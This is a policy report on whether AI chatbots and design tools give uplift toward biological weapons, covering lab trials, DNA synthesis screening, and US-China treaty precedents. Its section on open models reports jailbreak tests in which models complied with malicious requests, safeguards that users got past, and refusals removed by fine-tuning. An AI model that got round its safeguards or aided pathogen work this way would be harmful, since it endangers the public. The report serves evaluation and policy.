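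### Does AI help people make biological weapons?

Experts who met to advise the Federation of American Scientists (2026) worried about two kinds of AI. Chatbots can give biological knowledge to many more people, including malicious ones, while specialised biological design tools may increase what skilled scientists can do. Most experiments so far concern chatbots and try to measure uplift, which is how much more someone can do with AI than with other tools such as a web search.

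Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of AI assistance in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Each participant worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus, using a harmless one.

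Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. Active Site, which ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing such a result. AI users did better on some of the individual steps and usually got further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

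The trial is good evidence against a huge effect from the chatbots of mid-2025, but it can't rule out a smaller one that would still matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the real rates were so low that the trial lost much of its statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect roughly two times in three.

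AI helps novices much more with biology tasks on a computer than with work in a lab. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate as novices without chatbots. On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. But the participants answered questions and solved problems on a screen, and did no lab work such as keeping cells alive.

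Many biologists would explain the gap by tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and can't easily put into words. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits that explanation. But RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio later reviewed the transcripts and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The cause matters for forecasting, since better models may do little for a novice who lacks practical skill but could do a lot for one who failed because the chatbot was wrong.

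Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The participants had a stocked laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, which made the work easier than a real attempt. But they had only eight weeks, few knew how to use a chatbot well, and developers have released much stronger models since. New trials will struggle to keep up with these releases, since a team of four worked on this one for more than a year, according to METR (2026).

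Developers therefore rely mostly on their own tests. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each added stronger biological safeguards to a new model as a precaution, because they couldn't rule out that it would help a novice cause biological harm. In its June 2026 safety report on Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Companies have a conflict of interest when they judge their own products, though the finding that Mythos 5 could help attackers was unfavourable to Anthropic.

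Design tools raise a different worry, because their users are already experts. In August 2026 *Science* published a paper by American researchers who had used AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria. According to *Scientific American*, the researchers had posted the work online in September 2025, and other people had already adapted the open model behind it to new tasks. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor who works on biosecurity, told the magazine that AI agents might one day coach non-experts through biological design. If so, the distinction between the two kinds of AI would matter less.

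### Whether open models refuse

Most developers train their chatbots to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, but the training doesn't always work. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a risk evaluation which found that Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 refused such requests less reliably than American models did. In 2025 CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards and found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Those requests covered many kinds of harm, so the rates may be different for biological weapons.

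Both results favour the American companies, but closed American models also benefit from filters that run on the company's own computers. Users of an open model can leave such filters out. Safeguards are not a strong barrier elsewhere either. In the computer-based experiment, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

Since users can train away an open model's refusals, a tester learns more by removing them first and then measuring what the model can do. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published its gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and found that it still fell short of o3, a closed model that the company had already judged below its high-risk level. Moonshot or DeepSeek could run the same test before a release. If they didn't, American testers could run it afterwards without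 anyone's permission, but by then it would be too late to withhold the weights.

### Why the two countries might cooperate

An epidemic would harm both countries, so both have reason to keep biological weapons from small groups. They would also give up little, because both have renounced such weapons, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would deny both armies weapons they want to buy. China also has a historical reason for concern, because the Japanese army attacked Chinese towns with plague and other diseases during the Second World War.

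Unofficial talks have already produced a common list of aims. In February 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which is close to the Chinese foreign ministry, published their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*. They call for cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing biology, joint assessments of new risks, and technical safeguards for AI used in biology. They also ask governments to require suppliers of synthetic DNA to check orders and customers.

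This is unusually specific for a statement by groups from both countries, and mandatory screening would cost companies money. But neither group can commit its government, and the text leaves out the hardest subjects: inspections, government laboratories and the publication of model weights. Other unofficial talks have dealt with this danger. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held a dialogue on AI and security since 2019, and Brookings published a report in 2026 on a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors.

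*Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith's essay for the think tank Pacific Forum, deals with open models. He wants American intelligence agencies to watch online forums for signs that people are building dangerous biological models, and to exchange some of this information with China. He also wants the United States and its allies to develop standards for screening private biological work, then invite China to join. Exchanging warnings seems practical, since neither government would have to show its laboratories to the other. The plan is weaker on prevention, because it doesn't explain what either government should do if one of its own companies is about to publish a dangerous model.

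CNAS (2026) is less hopeful about this kind of cooperation and considers military AI easier to agree on, partly because distrust over COVID-19 complicates any talks on misuse. American officials have accused Beijing of hiding evidence about the pandemic's origin, and Chinese officials have suggested that the virus came from an American military laboratory. This dispute would make it harder to agree on a promise to explain future outbreaks, but it should matter less for a rule that companies selling synthetic DNA check their customers.

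### Four measures and how to check them

The two governments could agree on four kinds of measures without opening their military laboratories. The checks in the table are examples, and neither government has proposed them.

| Measure | How each side could check the other | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders and customers | Harmless test orders, sent by prior agreement to the other country's suppliers | Government laboratories that make their own DNA |
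| Tests of AI models before release | Its own tests of published weights; supervised access to closed models | Models that developers keep secret |
| Leaving dangerous data out of training | Developers' data records; tests of what the model can do | Retraining by later users |
| Notice of incidents | Comparison with medical reports, samples and suppliers' records | A false account of the cause |

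DNA screening has progressed furthest. Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA online, and a group with a dangerous design would need a way to make it physically. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier compares each order with known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack heads a company that already screens, and he complains that competitors who skip the checks can win the order. A mandatory rule would therefore help his business, though this doesn't invalidate his argument.

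Suppliers in several countries follow a voluntary code, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check orders. GenScript, a large supplier with factories in Nanjing, helped found the industry group behind the code. In 2017 the group estimated that its members had about 80% of the world's commercial capacity, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*.

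The United States has been moving towards compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. The White House issued a framework for federally funded research in April 2024, and a year later Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen all but the shortest orders with software verified by NIST, a federal standards agency. They must also confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

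A researcher who breaks the rule can lose federal funding for up to five years. The rule also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines must block jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised. NIST will test whether suppliers and their software catch dangerous orders, which is much better than relying on the suppliers' own assurances.

But privately funded laboratories can still buy from anyone. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money it needs. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules apply only inside the United States and leave many older benchtop machines in use. Screening software may also miss some AI-designed sequences, because most of it checks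 for similarity to known threats.

A bill before the Senate would extend screening to all gene synthesis providers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting such a law (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Their support appears sincere, but it also suits their companies because the law would put the cost of prevention on a different industry.

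Screening could spread abroad without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep their American customers, and notes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. This would work less well with China. A law passed in December 2025 restricts federal business with Chinese biotechnology companies that Washington considers a security risk, so some Chinese suppliers have little American business left to protect. Beijing would need its own reasons to make them screen.

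Testing models before release would be harder to agree on. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that American and Chinese laboratories compare how they test, and note that Washington and Moscow worked together on methods of verifying arms control during the Cold War. To avoid spreading dangerous knowledge, the two sides might have to exchange scores and general methods but not the test questions. A Chinese company would also want to know whether a bad score would stop it from publishing its model. If so, Beijing would expect the same rule for American open models, and probably for American companies that sell access to closed ones.

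Withholding training data works best for biological design tools. A model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect people should be worse at designing them, and the developers of at least one leading open tool have left out such data. The gap may not last, because someone with the data can train a published model further. Governments would therefore have to control access to the most dangerous data as well. They might manage this for new laboratory results, but older genomes have been in public databases for years.

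The two governments could notify each other of incidents through the channel they agreed on in September 2026. The useful notices would be those sent before an outbreak, for example when a supplier in one country gets a suspicious order from a customer in the other. Police could check the order against the supplier's records within days. A warning sent after people had fallen ill would arrive during an argument about blame.

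### Is any agreement realistic?

Lewis, who writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, thinks that calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are "disconnected from reality". In his view, countries reach such agreements only when they share a fear, agree that they have to act on it and keep the number of participants small. The Cuban missile crisis gave American and Soviet leaders such a fear. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, and China seems to believe it can manage the danger without slowing down. He warns that Beijing might enter negotiations to hold back American companies, since in past arms talks it proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

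He also doubts that AI changes much. He argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and may infect the attacker. Japanese attacks in China killed many thousands of people, and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, so he is wrong to say that the only uses have been two small attacks by cults. But he is correct that making a pathogen and causing an epidemic are different tasks, and Hong and colleagues tested only part of the first, which is easier.

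His article appeared on 31 August 2026, less than a month before Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks on AI's risks. The agreement weakens his claim that China won't discuss the subject seriously, though agreeing to talk is a small concession. The fear of infecting oneself also restrains a government far more than a group that wants to kill at random, which is the kind of group both countries worry about.

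The main problem with Lewis's argument is that it concerns a new agreement to limit AI, when most of the useful measures don't need one. The BWC already bans the weapons, and each country can require its own companies to screen DNA orders and test models. Lewis himself prefers to build on existing agreements. One route is the Security Council, where the US, China and every other member voted in 2004 to require all countries to keep biological weapons from non-state actors. A new resolution could require DNA screening everywhere and would bind governments without ratification, although Russia could veto it.

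His doubts about verification also apply mostly to factories and laboratories. Nobody can tell from outside whether a fermentation tank holds beer or a pathogen grown for a weapon, but a test order shows fairly quickly whether a DNA company checks its customers. A few successful tests wouldn't prove that every supplier complied, but they would give each government more evidence than the BWC has ever provided.

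Both powers would probably accept screening and the exchange of testing methods, as long as each passed its own rules. Inspections of government laboratories are much less likely, because the American objections of 2001 still hold and China would worry about its own secrets. An NTI report argues that openness is necessary but not sufficient for confidence in the BWC, and the two governments have offered each other very little of it. They would still suspect each other's biodefence research even if every DNA company in both countries screened perfectly.

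Limits on publishing strong open models fall somewhere in between. Beijing would be giving up an advantage to prevent a harm that no trial has yet measured well, and Washington doesn't require such limits of its own companies. For now, Washington doesn't require every DNA supplier to screen its orders either, so an American negotiator who asked China to do so would have to admit that a privately funded laboratory in Boston can still buy DNA from a company that doesn't.

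## Which arms treaties both powers ratified, and why

The United States and China have both joined the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Both signed the nuclear test ban but never ratified it, and neither has signed the ban on landmines. These five cases give some idea of which limits on AI-enabled weapons the two governments might accept.

### How each country becomes bound

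An American president can sign a treaty but can't ratify it until two-thirds of the senators present have voted for it, which means 67 votes if all 100 attend. The Senate can also attach conditions or never hold a vote.

One alternative for a president who lacks the Senate votes for a treaty is an executive agreement, which is equally binding under international law. Congress can approve one by simple majorities in both chambers, as it did in 1972 with the first Soviet–American limits on long-range missiles. The president can make one alone on some subjects, but a 1961 US law forbids militarily significant limits on the armed forces without a treaty or an act of Congress.

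The other route is a political commitment, which has no legal force. Examples are the Lima statement on nuclear weapons and a 2014 memorandum in which the American and Chinese defence ministries set rules for encounters between their ships. The ministries added a section on aircraft in 2015 and could add one on uncrewed vessels without the Senate's consent.

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. It has about 170 members and meets roughly every two months. The State Council can approve lesser agreements. The Communist Party's leaders settle important questions beforehand, so the committee doesn't defeat treaties in public, but it can leave them undecided. The government submitted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty around 2000, and the committee still hasn't approved it.

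A promise's legal form affects how long it lasts, but less than one might expect. Presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Most arms treaties require several months' notice of withdrawal, while a political commitment, such as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran that Trump abandoned in 2018, can end without notice. Yet the American moratorium on nuclear tests, which rests on policy alone, has held since 1992, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026).

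China has seldom left an arms treaty, partly because it has joined few that limit weapons it wants. Its leaders change less often than America's, but no Chinese court or opposition party could hold them to a treaty they decided to ignore.

### What the new Senate changes

KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January 2027. If they all supported a treaty, it would still need 11 Republican votes. Republican support for past arms treaties has varied too much to show whether that is realistic. The Chemical Weapons Convention won 29 Republican votes in 1997 and the New START nuclear treaty with Russia won 13 in 2010, but the nuclear test ban won only four in 1999.

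Democrats will gain control of the Senate's agenda. In the 1990s Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, delayed the chemical weapons treaty and refused for two years to hold hearings on the test ban. A Democratic chairman could hold hearings on an AI treaty, but only if Trump had sent one to the Senate. Democrats also won the House, so if the president wanted an executive agreement, Congress could approve it with the votes of about four Republican senators, enough to reach the 60 usually needed to end debate.

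The current Senate will sit until Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a treaty negotiated by his successor would go to a Senate with some newly elected members.

### Five treaties and their dates

Unless the table says otherwise, each date is when the country's consent reached the treaty's official keeper. The UN keeps most arms treaties, but countries joining the BWC deposit their papers with Washington, London or Moscow, as AMPEID's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* explains. *Multilateral Treaties* (2021), a list comparing the two countries' memberships, gives the BWC dates. The chemical weapons dates come from OPCW's *States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention as at 16 June 2018* (2018).

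| Treaty | United States | China | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 26 March 1975 | 15 November 1984 | No inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 25 April 1997 | 25 April 1997 | Declarations and inspections |
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers | 21 January 2009 | 4 November 1998 | None |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Signed 24 September 1996; Senate rejected it 13 October 1999 | Signed 24 September 1996; not ratified | Worldwide sensors; on-site inspections once in force |
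| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Never signed | Never signed | Annual reports and fact-finding missions |

### Biological and chemical weapons

Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. Germs are slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A ban would also discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Senate approved the convention unanimously in 1974.

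The People's Republic of China took no part in negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention because it didn't take its UN seat until October 1971. When it joined in 1984, it complained that the treaty had no effective means of verification, but both China and the United States joined despite the lack of inspections.

US policy on chemical weapons shows how much a country's position can change. Reaching Critical Will's *chemical weapons* attributes the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which forbids the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, to horror at the gas attacks of the First World War. The United States signed the protocol, but the chemical industry and the US Army's gas service lobbied against it, and the Senate shelved it. The United States didn't ratify it until 1975.

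By the 1990s neither obstacle remained. In 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile, and chemical companies had helped to work out the new convention's inspection rules. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members. The industry's trade association estimated that staying out could cost American companies $600 million a year in sales, so they had more to fear from that than from the convention's rules.

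Washington also worried about chemical attacks by other countries and terrorists. Iraq had used gas against Iranian troops and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s, and in 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. China wanted to protect its growing chemical industry from trade restrictions. It also wanted Japan to remove the many chemical shells that the Japanese army had abandoned in China by 1945, as the convention requires.

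China's Standing Committee approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in December 1996, but Beijing didn't deposit its ratification until 25 April 1997, the day after the US Senate approved the treaty. Beijing may not have wanted to be bound before Washington was.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate of about 500 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*. Members can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at short notice, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has taken place. An American law lets the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds. Both powers therefore opened chemical plants to inspectors without much risk to their most secret sites.

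### A test ban that neither ratified

The test ban has the best verification system of the five treaties, but the two powers did not both ratify it. Its sensors detect shock waves in the ground and the ocean and sample the air for radioactive particles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the treaty's organisation is confident the sensors can detect any militarily relevant test in the world.

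Many Republican senators opposed the test ban treaty because they thought a country might be able to hide very small explosions, and because the directors of the American weapons laboratories wouldn't promise that computer simulations could keep warheads reliable for decades. Supporters saw India's and Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests as a reason for a ban, while opponents saw them as proof that a ban wouldn't stop the countries they worried about. The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

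The United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, and China 45. China therefore had less data for simulations and more to lose from a permanent halt. It also had little reason to bind itself while the United States remained free to test. Russia gave a similar reason in 2023, when it withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association.

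The treaty's rules make the problem worse, because it takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This protects each of the 44 from being bound while another stays out, but it also lets any one of them block the treaty from taking effect. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* counts 178 ratifications, but nine of the 44 have not ratified.

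India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva, where decisions required consensus, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. India still hasn't signed it.

### A ban on landmines, and the limits both accepted

In the mid-1990s the Red Cross estimated that landmines were killing or injuring about 2,000 people a month. A worldwide campaign to ban them won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997, but neither power signed the resulting treaty. The United States wanted an exception for mines defending South Korea. China, with its long land borders, considered mines a legitimate means of defence.

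Both powers accepted a 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that restricts mines without banning them. Anti-personnel mines must contain enough metal for a detector to find, equivalent to at least eight grams of iron. At least 90% of those dropped from aircraft or fired by artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. China joined in 1998 and opted to postpone some requirements for up to nine years. The United States joined in 1999. So the two powers will sometimes accept limits on a weapon they want to keep, at least if they have time to replace their stocks.

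The ban has also become less secure. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

### Banning blinding lasers before wide use

Campaigners against autonomous weapons cite the ban on blinding lasers as their most hopeful precedent, because governments agreed on it before any army had used such lasers widely. Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring the weapons illegal at a Red Cross conference in 1986. A few governments interested in the lasers objected, and most others knew nothing about them and thought they were science fiction, according to ICRC's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. The Red Cross then brought together eye doctors, lawyers and weapons experts to study what the lasers could do. A portable laser could burn a soldier's retina from far away, and surgeons could do almost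 nothing to repair it.

By 1995 the US Army was preparing to produce a rifle-mounted laser for use against optical sights, and Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms company, was advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes two or three kilometres away. Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes, and on 1 September that year the defence secretary, William Perry, renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently.

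Six weeks later, delegates in Vienna adopted the protocol. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, called the American position a "stunning reversal" of a 22-year-old policy and credited officials at the highest level of the Clinton administration. The US Army cancelled its rifle laser that autumn.

Washington had a selfish reason to change its mind. American forces depended heavily on pilots and on soldiers looking through optical sights, so a cheap blinding weapon could have hurt them more than most other forces. The lasers would also have added little to what American soldiers could already do, since a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him. Beijing has said much less about its reasons, but the protocol required it to give up little more than one minor export.

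The protocol is also very narrow. It forbids armies to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, defined as vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes and no prospect of recovery. It doesn't forbid research or stockpiling, and it doesn't cover blindness that results from a legitimate attack on optical equipment. Armies could keep their range-finders, their lasers for guiding bombs and even lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

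Rahmi, Danial and Susanti have assessed the LY-1, a newer Chinese laser weapon, against these rules. A laser built to burn drones would presumably be legal, even if it blinded a pilot who happened to look at it.

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* records that China accepted the protocol in November 1998. The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* shows that the United States accepted it more than ten years later. Few people opposed the protocol in the meantime, but the Senate didn't vote on it until 2008.

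The CCW's members adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, although some press reports have said that the CCW has made no new law in 30 years. Both powers have joined the protocol, which requires the parties to a conflict to help clear unexploded shells and bombs but doesn't ban any weapon.

No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since 1995. That is only weak evidence that the ban works, because armies had little interest in the lasers and might not have used them anyway. The US decision to give up a weapon it was about to produce is more impressive. But there were very few of the lasers, and no general had built a war plan around them, whereas thousands of drone pilots, factory managers and officers already depend on drones that are close to autonomous.

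### What separates the treaties that succeeded

Inspections, public horror and prior disasters don't explain which of these five treaties both powers ratified. Both ratified the bans on biological weapons and blinding lasers, which have no inspections, but neither ratified the test ban, which has excellent sensors. Public horror at landmines didn't bring either power into the mine ban. No disaster preceded the laser protocol, and neither power ratified the test ban even after the nuclear tests of 1998.

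The Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes intrusive inspections on members without nuclear weapons, while the United States and China only volunteer some civilian sites. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that countries accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. This may be true of many countries, but the treaty did not require the two powers to accept the same inspections. The United States did let Soviet inspectors into missile bases under a 1987 treaty, but China has never accepted anything similar for its nuclear forces.

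Both powers joined three bans, and in each case the United States had decided to give up the weapon before the Senate voted. Nixon had ended the biological programme, Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the chemical stockpile, and Perry had renounced blinding lasers. Without these earlier decisions, it would be too easy to conclude in hindsight that any banned weapon must have been useless. Neither country joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, which both armed forces still wanted.

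The test ban is an awkward case because a government can suspend testing much more easily than it can promise never to resume. Washington had stopped testing four years before it signed the treaty, but the weapons laboratories and many senators wanted to be able to start again.

The table applies five conditions to these cases and to two possible AI agreements. The first would be the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Under the second, which covers AI-enabled biological weapons, both countries would require DNA screening and tests of AI models before release.

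| Condition | Three bans both joined | Test ban | Mine ban | Autonomous weapons | AI-enabled biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both armed forces can do without the weapon | Met | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Met |
| No powerful group at home would lose much | Met | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Unknown |
| Cheating would gain little, or the other side would notice | Met | Unknown | Met | Unmet | Unknown |
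| Both fear the weapon in other hands | Met | Met | Met | Unknown | Met |
| The rule leaves ordinary uses alone | Met | Met | Met | Met | Unknown |

Only the top two conditions clearly separate success from failure, and they overlap, since an army that wants a weapon is itself a powerful group. Five treaties are also far too few to test five conditions, but other treaties fit the pattern. Both powers have joined bans on putting nuclear weapons in orbit or on the seabed and on changing the weather as a weapon, none of which their armed forces much wanted to do. Both forces want to keep cluster munitions, and neither country has joined the ban on them. Still, the evidence about Chinese motives is thin, and the list leaves out weapons that nobody tried to ban.

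### Applying the conditions to AI

The proposed ban on autonomous weapons looks much more like the mine ban than the laser protocol. Both militaries want the weapons, and either could gain a real wartime advantage by cheating. Each country fears the other's drones, but so far this has given both a reason to buy more. The proposal would, however, still allow ordinary uses such as ships' automatic guns.

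Limits like those on mines would be more realistic. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements, which experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent yet. But some features of a drone are physical. For example, a treaty could limit how long an autonomous drone may search for targets, and inspectors could measure its battery or fuel tank. These measurements wouldn't show whether a person approved each attack, but the limit would keep a forgotten drone from searching for days. The CCW's members will spend the next two years working on an instrument, which gives them time to consider such limits.

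Biological weapons meet the most important condition, because both governments renounced them decades ago. AI could weaken that commitment by making pathogens more controllable and so more useful to an army, but there is no public evidence that either army wants such weapons.

The control measures also raise doubts. Developers of open models would resist a test that could block a release, and a model that failed the test might be valuable for ordinary medical research. Placing test orders with DNA suppliers can't reveal what happens in a government laboratory.

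A cap on frontier AI training would fail the top two conditions, because both governments and their largest technology companies want stronger models.

If the past is any guide, a treaty on autonomous weapons would begin with Washington or Beijing deciding to give up a particular kind. Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive in June 2026, and the new version could therefore be a better early sign than the next meeting in Geneva. If it renounced drones that hunt people without human approval, for example, a ban on them would become much more likely.
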